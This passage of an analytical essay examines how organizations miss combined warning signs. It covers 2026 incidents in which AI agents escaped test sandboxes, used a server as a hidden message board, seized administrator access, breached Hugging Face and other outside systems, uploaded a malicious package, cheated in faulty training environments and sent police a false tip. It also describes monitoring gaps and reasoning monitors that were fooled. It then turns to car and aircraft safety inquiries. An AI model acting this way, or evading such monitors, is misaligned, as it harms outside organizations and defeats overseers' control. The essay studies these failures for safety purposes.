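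The deletion bug is a better candidate for an aggregation failure. It involved the interaction between Claude Code's conversation management, Anthropic's API and the model's reasoning feature. The change that introduced it passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce, so the combination of changes helped hide a fault, whereas the usual worry is that it will cause one. One of the experiments, a change to how the program displayed Claude's thinking, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions.

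Anthropic later checked whether an AI reviewer could have found the bug. Claude Opus 4.7 found it when given all the relevant code repositories, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests that a reviewer who could see all the relevant code could have found the bug. But Opus 4.7 came out three weeks after users first encountered the bug in March, and Anthropic already knew which code changes to examine when it ran the check. The result is therefore weak evidence that a joint review would have caught the bug in time.

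Anthropic tested how the word limits affected quality, but its tests were too narrow. If another team was already running the broader evaluation, separate ownership may have contributed. Otherwise, the narrow tests are enough to explain why Anthropic missed the problem.

Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. For any change that might reduce intelligence, it will also add a trial period and a gradual release. These measures are sensible, but they resemble its promise seven months earlier to use more sensitive evaluations. The second incident suggests that Anthropic hadn't extended its improved checks far enough to protect Claude Code. It doesn't prove that the earlier reform failed, because the 2025 faults were in the servers and the 2026 changes were in the product built on them.

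The company also wants more of its staff to use the exact public version of Claude Code instead of the version it uses to test new features. After the GPT-4o update, Lambert had criticized leading labs for a similar habit. Many of their employees use carefully written prompts or special versions of the models, so they may not notice problems that ordinary users have.

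## Company reports on AI agents that reached outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. More than six weeks earlier, OpenAI staff had seen an agent using the internet without permission. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic searched its own records and found that Claude had also broken into outside organizations' systems.

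Both companies' agents reached outside systems during tests, so there was no launch to approve and no product team weighing user ratings against safety. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products' availability, so the usual reliability and value metrics would have looked normal throughout. The divisions that mattered were between the people who handled security, those who ran the tests, those who trained the models and those who studied the models' behavior.

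### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. In its August 2026 technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains that it ran the test in sandboxes, or isolated computing environments. It switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure everything the models could do. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. During training in May, agents had begun leaving notes for one another in files on that server, and some had used it to get onto the internet.

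| Date | What happened | How OpenAI classed it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access | No category given | No response described |
| June 27 | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym | Cybersecurity alert | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
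| July 4–6 | Heavy agent activity knocked out the package server, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control | Outage, then security incident | OpenAI rebuilt the server and fixed the flaws it had found |
| July 7 | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests | No category given | Agents reached the internet again on July 8 |
| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual account activity connected with the server | Cybersecurity alert, later linked to ExploitGym | Responders began stopping the tests within six hours |

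The break-in itself lasted from July 11 to 13, after the restart.

OpenAI doesn't say which team noticed the agent in late May or whom that team told. The team may have kept the observation to itself or reported it to someone who did nothing about it.

Staff who responded to the June 27 alert found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the message board, or see why it mattered, when they dealt with the outage more than a week later. The information seems to have been lost between on-call staff and their own leaders rather than between departments.

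OpenAI doesn't say why the on-call staff let the run continue. They may have expected a hacking test to produce suspicious network activity, and once they had traced the scan to ExploitGym, they could conclude that no outsider had broken in. If so, they misclassified the June 27 warning. A specialist in model behavior would have been more likely to ask why agents with separate assignments were working together.

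Agents had gained administrator control of the server on June 26, the day before the alert, but the security investigation missed this. OpenAI discovered it only through a reliability problem, after the server stopped working.

OpenAI then treated the problem mainly as a set of software flaws. It rebuilt the server, removed shared login details from new research jobs, and reported the vulnerability to the supplier. On July 6, the rebuilt server rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. An engineer checking the repair could see the rejections as good news, while someone worried about the agents could see them as a sign that the agents were still trying to get out.

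Repairing the server also couldn't undo what the models had learned. The agents that devised a new message board on July 8 came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board was in use. When OpenAI later reviewed records of the models' reasoning, it found that training had reinforced such improvised communication. The people who trained the model might have thought of that, but a security engineer would have had little reason to. This is the clearest sign that OpenAI needed several teams' knowledge to judge whether a restart was safe.

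Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to find out whether its data was affected. It connected the break-in to the agents only on July 20, when responders following up the latest alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Fortune (2026) counts this delay of about a week among the main findings of OpenAI's report.

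Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. Better monitoring might help with signs that nobody notices, but it helps much less when somebody has already investigated a sign and decided to tolerate it.

### Monitoring that covered coding but not research

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a company can have another model check this text for signs of trouble. OpenAI had done so for some time, but it had concentrated on its staff's coding agents and given less attention to research workloads, including training runs and tests like ExploitGym.

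As a result, OpenAI was watching some of its least restricted agents least closely. It later tested its product safeguards on the same behavior. A system that reviews a coding agent's risky actions before the agent takes them would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. Agents compromised systems outside the test less than one-hundredth as often when they ran with the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product. OpenAI had a sound reason to leave such protections out of a test of maximum ability, but their absence made the sandbox and the monitoring more important.

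OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That might have been enough time to stop them, but OpenAI expanded and revised the system after the incident, when it knew what to look for. The company had already received the June 27 alert two weeks before the breach, so another alert would have helped only if the person who received it had made a different decision.

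In *What Happened*, the commentator thezvi argues that there was "no meaningful supervision in the first place", which would support the explanation that nobody measured the risk. This fairly describes how OpenAI monitored the reasoning of its research agents. The company learned only from later reviews that the agents had cheated and probed systems outside the task more often as training went on. But the claim is too strong for the whole incident, because staff noticed the agents in May and investigated them in June.

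### 198 tasks that no model had solved

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them, or about 22%. The test's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

As a measurement flaw, this looks minor. If all 198 tasks are impossible, the highest possible score is 700 out of 898, or 78%. But that limit is the same for every model, so the test can still show which model is better. A team responsible only for the scores would have little reason to remove the bad tasks quickly.

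The harm appeared elsewhere, because an agent that can't solve a task as intended may keep looking for another way to get the answer. OpenAI found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to join the message board. It had also trained the research model behind most of the break-in to be persistent and to work with other agents. Both qualities are useful, and the package server was also a reasonable choice because it gave agents the software they needed without a direct internet connection. The harm came partly from combining these with impossible tasks.

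Impossible tasks had been producing parts of this behavior for two months before the break-in, although OpenAI calls the break-in a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". On May 8, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't open, and it tried to reach them through the package server. Four days later, another agent posted the first note on the message board because it lacked a file.

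The figure of 47 doesn't isolate the effect of impossible tasks, because some of the 198 tasks may just be very hard, and hard tasks also keep agents working longer. Still, the link is plausible enough to give other companies reason to act on it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle, because agents often look for other routes when a challenge isn't.

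### OpenAI's plan for future alerts

OpenAI concluded that its usual categories for safety and security incidents don't always suit the new ways in which AI agents can misbehave. Spotting such behavior may take specialists in alignment, safety, security and the later stages of training. The company already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, and it is adding a procedure for misaligned behavior that will

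- define which behaviors staff must escalate and how urgently,
- set out how alerts from monitors and employees reach the right people,
- name the teams that must take part in a response, and
- specify who can pause or end the activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

The last of these states who has the authority to make which decisions. It covers both decisions that let the agents continue: the advice on June 27 and the restart on July 7.

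OpenAI also changed what staff should do when they aren't sure whether an alarm is real. In June, on-call staff seem to have needed a reason to stop the run. OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It aims for its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior, and the most severe alerts will page them at any hour. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

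It's unclear whether the rule would have worked on June 27, because that depends on what counts as a false alarm. The scan was real, so a strict responder would have paused the run, but one who considered scanning normal in a hacking test might have dismissed the alert. OpenAI also wrote that it still had to define the named teams and decision rights, so the plan is evidence of what the company thought was missing, but doesn't show that it has since put those things in place.

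thezvi puts the initial investigation at about $7 million in computing costs and expects a larger cost from teams dropping other work. Stopping one test for a few weeks in June would probably have been much cheaper. The difficulty is that on-call staff who stop a test can see the cost right away, and they may never find out what they prevented.

### Joint ownership or better containment at OpenAI

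There is a strong case for calling the Hugging Face incident an aggregation failure, because the evidence existed before the harm. A single group with the authority to stop the tests could have known about the internet access in May, the message board, the takeover of the server and the model's training, and would then have had good grounds to keep the tests off on July 7. This judgment relies partly on hindsight, since OpenAI lists the warnings that preceded the break-in but doesn't say how many similar alerts its hacking tests produced without consequences.

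OpenAI knowingly accepted some of the risk. On-call staff understood that agents were misusing the server and advised letting the run continue, and the company restarted its tests two days after learning that agents had taken the server over. But if its leaders hadn't heard about the message board, they accepted only the risk from a repaired software fault, which was much smaller than the real risk. That account also reflects better on OpenAI, and confirming it would require internal messages. According to Fortune, the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research focused on how the agents collaborated. OpenAI doesn't explain in its report why it restarted the tests so quickly, or whether a deadline played any part.

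Better containment alone might have been enough. In response to the July 19 alert, OpenAI blocked the research sandboxes' access to the package server and later removed the server from that environment. If it had done so on July 5, the agents couldn't have taken the route they took, even if no one understood their behavior.

On July 5, though, removing the server would have seemed a drastic response to flaws that engineers knew how to fix. The best reason for removing it was that capable agents were working together to get past it, which the leaders apparently didn't know. They wouldn't have needed to know this if the sandbox had been strong enough from the start. Once the company was relying on repairs, it needed the combined evidence to judge how much containment was enough.

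### An open connection in an outside tester's system

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a simpler failure, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations during tests of their hacking ability. Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environments. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither of them knew. In the most serious case, the models reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

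Anthropic began its search on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day, it had identified the three incidents from existing transcripts. The earliest dated from April, but none had been noticed before the search. On July 27, Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organizations.

In August, Anthropic acknowledged that its earlier monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had watched some high-risk tests live, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterward. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had put more effort into monitoring the coding agents their own staff used.

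Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Anthropic eventually identified four incidents involving seven test runs. A random 5% sample of its runs would have had about a 30% chance of including at least one of those seven, and a 20% sample would have had about a 79% chance.

The reviewer would also have to recognize the problem, and an automated reviewer might not. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read models' reasoning and found that these would have missed the incident that worried the company most. The model's reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, which led the monitors to classify the incident as posing no risk to anyone.

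The fourth incident, from January, was discovered only in August, when staff were gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR. The July search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

Anthropic also changed its classification of the incidents. In July, it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", largely because the models' reasoning had treated the real systems as simulated. By September, it had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The model's behavior didn't meaningfully change when the reruns made it clearer that the systems were real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic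 now identified biased reasoning and recklessness as faults in its models. If it had kept the first classification, it could have stopped at closing the connection and learned much less about the model.

The explanation that nobody measured the risk fits these incidents well. Neither company knew about the connection, and Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of behavior this serious. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and could not be solved within bounds. There is little evidence that leaders knowingly accepted the danger, although they accepted a system in which people read few of the transcripts.

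Separate ownership probably contributed, because each company could assume that the other had checked the connection. Anthropic says that either company could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. But there is no sign that the companies needed to combine what they knew to spot the problem. One person responsible for checking the connection before each test might have been enough.

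Isolating the environments as intended would almost certainly have prevented all four incidents too, as Anthropic believes.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations. The institute no longer makes internet access standard in these tests. Tests that need the internet can't rely on isolation, so their safety depends on how the model behaves and whether someone can stop it in time.

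### Training flags that reviewers dismissed

Anthropic trains its models partly in reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks that reward a model for succeeding. In a faulty environment, cheating may be one way to earn the reward, or the only way. Automated monitors flag suspicious environments, and a person checks each flag. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

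By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. During a freeze on changes in April, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems that included cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

A reviewer can also have good reason to distrust the monitor's flags. Suppose 100 of 1,000 environments are faulty, and the monitor flags 80% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. It would flag 80 faulty environments and 90 sound ones, so more than half the flags would be wrong. A reviewer who came to doubt the flags for this reason would be right more often than not, but would still let some faulty environments through.

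Faulty training environments can affect a model's behavior well beyond the original task. In an experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved better. This is good evidence that faulty environments can cause such behavior, but Anthropic concentrated the faults on purpose, so the experiment doesn't establish that the dismissed flags led to the break-ins. Anthropic suspects only a partial connection between imperfect environments and those incidents.

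The monitors detected the problem, but reviewers dismissed the flags as false, so they weren't knowingly accepting a risk. Neither rival explanation fits these dismissals well. They are closer to the experiments in which a group hears an important fact and gives it too little weight. Better containment wouldn't have helped much, because a model can carry what it learns in training into every later use.

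It's less clear whether the division between teams was to blame. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag, and it expects its monitors to become more accurate as it works more closely with the environments' owners. An owner may know immediately whether a strange result is a fault or an acceptable shortcut. But an owner who needs the environment for a training run has a reason to call the flag a false alarm, so the reviewer should probably keep the final decision.

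### Real websites and a false police tip

In October, Anthropic reported a milder group of incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server,
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website,
- working around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and
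- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a web tool.

Some cases involved the websites of federal, state and local agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House. The company judged that the real-world impact was minimal and that the behavior was much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

On July 18, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip through a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which draws on local coverage. The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The tip doesn't seem to have diverted police resources.

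Anthropic notified the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent the tip. Mitchell cites a report that the company took more than two months to discover the tip, which means it notified the police less than three weeks after the discovery. After the July search, Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organizations within three days of identifying the break-ins.

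The model sent the tip before Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe as the four break-ins. The scan may not have included this transcript, or it may have included it and ranked it as minor. Submitting a public form requires no hacking, so a search designed around cyberattacks could easily give it a low priority, though a detective on the case might rank it much higher. If the scan did rank it as minor, the tip would be another misclassified warning, but the simpler explanation is that nobody was checking for this sort of action.

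Anthropic has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This should prevent an agent from submitting a real form during those tests. But the October report also covers Claude's use inside the company, and some of that work may need the web. For that work, Anthropic will still have to notice when an agent does something it shouldn't on someone else's website, and make someone responsible for telling the site's owner promptly.

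## Outside investigations of Uber, Cruise, General Motors and Boeing

Most of what the public knows about incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic comes from the companies themselves. Outsiders have examined some failures at car and aircraft companies in much more detail. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. General Motors took years to recall cars with an ignition switch linked to at least 13 deaths. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

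### What outside investigators can find out

An outside investigator can check people's statements against records those people don't control. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that can subpoena evidence, investigated the Uber crash. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator in the driver's seat said she had been attending to the car's control tablet, but the tablet's log showed that she hadn't touched it. Records that the police obtained from video services showed that her account had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. Uber could have checked the tablet's log without outside help, but it probably couldn't have obtained the streaming records.

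The other three inquiries were less independent. Cruise and General Motors (GM) each hired a law firm to investigate, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) chartered the Boeing panel to review a certification process that the FAA itself had run. Cruise's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people for the report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. But the firm couldn't compel anyone to talk, and some contractors who had been at the scene didn't talk to it after Cruise laid them off. It also didn't interview any of the regulators who accused Cruise of misleading them.

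All four inquiries began after a disaster, so the investigators already knew which of the company's decisions to examine. They also had no comparison group of companies that divided their work the same way and had no accident. Suppose 80% of similar companies divide responsibility for safety badly. Four companies picked at random would all have the problem 41% of the time (0.8⁴), so finding it in four disasters would be weak evidence that it causes them. The reports are much better evidence of how information moved inside one company than of how much danger a given structure adds.

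### Uber's suppressed braking

The Uber car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, was traveling at about 44 mph at night when a woman walked a bicycle across the road ahead. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle |
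| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, but not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognized an emergency and held back from braking |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and began a gradual slowdown |

Each time Uber's software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it often treated her as standing still. It also could not assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might intend to cross.

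Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. It didn't alert the operator when that second began. If the braking Uber allowed could still prevent a collision after that second, the car would brake. If not, it would only sound an alarm and slow gradually, because Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

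Uber told the NTSB that it had added the pause because of false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. That was a real problem for an experimental system, and a sudden stop can cause a crash. But after the accident, Uber removed the pause and reported no increase in false alarms in tests at up to 25 mph.

The pause was only part of the problem. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within Uber's braking limits, it would still have hit the woman at more than 30 mph, instead of 39. If the braking had built up as quickly as Uber allowed after the crash, the speed would have been in the low twenties.

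Uber had meanwhile removed two other protections. It switched off Volvo's automatic braking whenever the experimental system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritize one system's commands over the other's. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the accident, assuming perfect sensors, its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A new tablet had made note-taking easier, and the change let Uber put more test cars on the road.

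Each decision had a reason, and each left more to the person in the driver's seat. Suppose that person, a second operator and Volvo's system would each independently miss one hazard in ten. All three would miss the same hazard only one time in 1,000. Removing either backup raises that to one in 100, which a team might accept, but the combined effect of removing both is to raise it to one in ten.

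Different parts of Uber also had different evidence of the risk from jaywalkers. Trainers used motorized dummies to prepare operators for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met them during tests. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Yet the software didn't allow for people who intended to cross outside a crosswalk. The NTSB doesn't describe what the trainers and programmers told each other, so it's unclear whether anyone had pointed out the mismatch.

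No one at Uber's self-driving division was responsible for assessing all of this together. The division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, no dedicated safety manager and no plan that assigned safety duties to its departments. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, handled safety on top of other work. The accident record also gave little cause for alarm, because in 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle had hit Uber's.

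After the crash, Uber set up a safety department independent of its development and testing teams, and let any employee request a halt to testing. This supports the economists' argument for giving hard-to-measure work to a separate team. Uber had since tested only on a one-mile loop at low speed, so its experience doesn't show that the new structure worked.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety culture as the source of several contributing factors. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. In less than a year, managers had caught 18 operators using their phones and fired nine of them, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage from Uber's operator-facing cameras. So Uber's managers knowingly accepted each change, but there is no sign that anyone estimated the combined risk of the changes.

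### What each team at Cruise knew

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet with the woman underneath. According to Cruise, its software had classified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over was meant as a safety measure, to get the car out of traffic.

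The dragging took seconds, so no conversation between teams that night could have prevented it. Cruise could still control whether its cars kept driving with the same flaw, and whether regulators learned enough to decide for themselves if the cars should stay on the road.

| Who | What they knew | When |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor at the scene | Saw blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car stopped | Night of October 2 |
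| Remote-assistance contractors in Arizona | One later described seeing and hearing "the bumps", and another saw the car pulling over | Probably at once |
| Engineering | The director of systems integrity worked out from the car's data that it had moved with the woman underneath | 3:45 a.m. |
| Crisis team of more than 100 people | Discussed the movement | 6:00 a.m. |
| Senior leaders | Discussed the dragging and whether to correct public statements | 6:45 a.m. |
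| Legal | A deputy general counsel treated the movement as the biggest issue, while the chief legal officer said he learned of the dragging around noon | From 9:05 a.m. |
| Public affairs | A vice president said she first noticed the movement when she watched the video with the mayor's adviser | 9:05 a.m. |
| Paralegal who wrote the federal crash report | Said he didn't know about the dragging | Filed at 2:37 p.m. |

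The self-driving safety researcher Philip Koopman stresses in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the remote contractors seemed to know almost immediately what had happened, while the crisis team had to work it out for itself the next morning. This is plausible but not certain, because it depends on notes from interviews that Cruise held more than a week later, and Fortune (2024) reports that the inquiry couldn't establish exactly what the remote team had seen.

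The contractor at the scene took more than 100 photos and videos. He said he was told to bring his phone in rather than post them in the usual Slack channel, and he thought this was to protect the woman's privacy. If he was right, Cruise misclassified a warning about the car as a privacy matter. The images reached a company database at 2:23 a.m. The full video from the car was ready at about the same time, but Cruise's system didn't notify anyone for another four hours, until it had processed the rest of the car's data.

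By 7 a.m. the leaders knew about the dragging. They decided not to add it to the company's public statement, and the communications team kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. Cruise dropped that line on October 13, after a lawyer objected. The head of communications argued that Cruise owed regulators the full story but owed the press nothing. Separate teams can't explain this part of the case, because the leaders knew what they were leaving out.

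The account of Cruise's briefings to regulators is less clear. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise's staff meant to play the full 45-second video at each briefing and answer questions about it. At the meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, a poor internet connection interrupted the video. At least two participants recalled that the presenter also paused it after the impact and never restarted it. Nobody mentioned the dragging, although staff had prepared an answer about it. NHTSA received the full video that afternoon.

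An hour after the NHTSA briefing began, Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Cruise staff and DMV officials still disagree about which video the DMV saw, and a check of the presenter's computer didn't settle it. But nobody mentioned the dragging to the DMV. Cruise's notes for the meeting left it out, even though two attendees had discussed it before the NHTSA briefing. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by then. As with the open secrets that Hussain and colleagues studied, each may have assumed that someone else would tell the DMV, or that the video would show it.

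NHTSA requires written reports to describe what happened after a crash as well as the crash itself. Before filing Cruise's ten-day update, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news, particularly about the pedestrian. One replied "Unfortunately no", referring to the pedestrian's medical condition. The paralegal took this to mean that there was no news of any kind and, eight days after the crash, filed a report with no updates. No lawyer seems to have reviewed it. At GM's urging, Cruise disclosed the car's movement after the crash in its 30-day report.

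On the afternoon of October 3, safety and engineering staff also asked the senior leaders whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided that the data didn't justify it. The accident was the first time a Cruise robotaxi had injured a pedestrian in over five million miles, and the chief executive called it an "edge case". The safety staff had no authority to ground the fleet themselves, and the leaders knowingly accepted the risk after hearing the evidence. Three weeks later, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, citing the car's behavior and the failure to disclose it.

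Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but didn't find that anyone had set out to mislead them. Employees said that Cruise had shown the full video to the city's police, fire and transport officials and discussed the dragging with them, which would suggest that it wasn't trying to hide it. But some employees passed on accounts of colleagues who felt lucky that the DMV hadn't noticed. Some 200 people passed through the shared channel that Cruise set up that night, but the company still needed one person responsible for making sure that each regulator knew about the dragging.

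### General Motors and the "customer convenience" problem

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other GM cars turned too easily. According to the legal review site Jotwell, when the switch slipped, it could shut off the engine and disable the airbags. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that engineers knew about the stalling by 2004, when a driver's knee brushed the key fob on a test track and the engine shut off. For 11 years, nobody at GM treated the switch as a safety problem.

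GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why. According to Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*, he found that staff regarded the stalls as a matter of "customer convenience" rather than a serious problem, so they gave them much less attention. They didn't realize that if the car shut down while moving, the airbags wouldn't work in a crash. Valukas attributed this to a failure to understand how GM had built its own car.

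Of the four cases, GM's is the clearest example of a misclassified warning. A stalling engine seems like a reliability problem, but GM classified it as a value problem. People who understood the airbags needed to see it as a safety problem. NASA made a similar mistake before the loss of the shuttle Columbia, when it treated damage from loose foam as a maintenance matter.

GM already had a committee to prevent this, but it didn't help. Valukas (2014), in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, describes a review group of engineers from across the vehicle who were supposed to notice when a problem in one part affected another. The switch went through "an astonishing number of committees", as quoted in NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), and Valukas couldn't determine who had made any decision. If a group is asked about convenience and none of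 its members is accountable for the result, it may never consider the airbags.

Other departments at GM had evidence too. Insurance Journal (2014) reports that GM's lawyers didn't act on warnings that the company could face punitive damages, while a product safety team tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company parking lot. An engineer had approved a new switch for cars from 2007 on, and GM's investigators struggled to explain why the newer cars didn't have the problem. They never compared the two switches, though doing so wouldn't have needed a new test program or any unusual insight.

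Critics don't accept that the problem was a misunderstanding. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, wrote to Valukas that he had left out material showing that GM's top management considered stalling a safety defect. *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* adds that GM had lost a major court case on this point, and that manufacturers had recalled cars for stalling more than 300 times. GM had also reported to the government 2,004 death and injury claims involving the recalled cars. Some of these claims may not have involved the switch, but they make it hard to argue that the company had no data.

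The court case is strong evidence against the idea that GM saw stalling as harmless, but weaker evidence that leaders knew about this switch and its effect on the airbags. Valukas found no deliberate cover-up and concluded that top officials knew few details. His independence is open to question, though, because a lawyer from his firm had been GM's general counsel from 2006 to 2009, while the problem was going on (New Economic Perspectives, *How Institutional Defects Get Ignored*, 2014).

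Valukas's assignment was also narrow. Valukas (2014) told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* that GM had asked him why the recall took so long. The Center for Auto Safety complains that he interviewed nobody about the 2001 decision to use the weaker switch, and the narrow assignment may be why.

### Boeing's unexamined whole

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX to make the controls feel right to pilots. The software could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. The two 737 MAX crashes happened on October 29, 2018, and March 10, 2019, according to testimony from the chairman of an FAA-chartered panel (Senate Commerce Committee, 2019).

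The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of members from the FAA, NASA and aviation regulators in several other countries, delivered *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) after four months. According to AVweb's *Review Panel*, the panel's central finding was that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function during certification.

The safety issues that the FAA (2022) later listed show why that mattered. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS could also reset and repeat its command, and it had considerable power over the aircraft's trim, the setting that holds the nose up or down. Someone who studied these features separately might have concluded that the sensor seldom failed and that pilots could correct a single command. But if the sensor stuck at a false reading, the commands could keep coming.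 Suppose each command moved the trim by five units and the pilots reversed four of those units before the next. After ten commands and corrections, the trim would be off by ten units.

This is a combined effect within one product, of the kind that Leveson warns about.

The panel gave several reasons why the FAA missed the problem. The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing, and its own "limited involvement" left it unable to assess Boeing's proposals properly, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). Insurance Journal (2019) reports that the FAA had assigned too few specialists and that they knew too little about MCAS. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) adds that Boeing hadn't briefed regulators adequately and that certification requirements hadn't kept up with increasingly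 complex aircraft. As a result, the FAA officials who could have demanded a review of the whole system didn't know enough to do so.

Some Boeing employees who were closer to the design had authority to approve design changes on the FAA's behalf, and the panel found signs that the company had put "undue pressures" on them. Unlike the safety reviewer in the pharmacy example, they had formal power, but they worked for the company whose aircraft they were approving. An AI company's safety team could face similar pressure if it has a veto but its members' careers are not protected.

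The panel studied certification, so its findings can't establish what Boeing's leaders knew. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. People therefore withheld some of the missing information, and better coordination would have done little to prevent that.

### How the four cases compare

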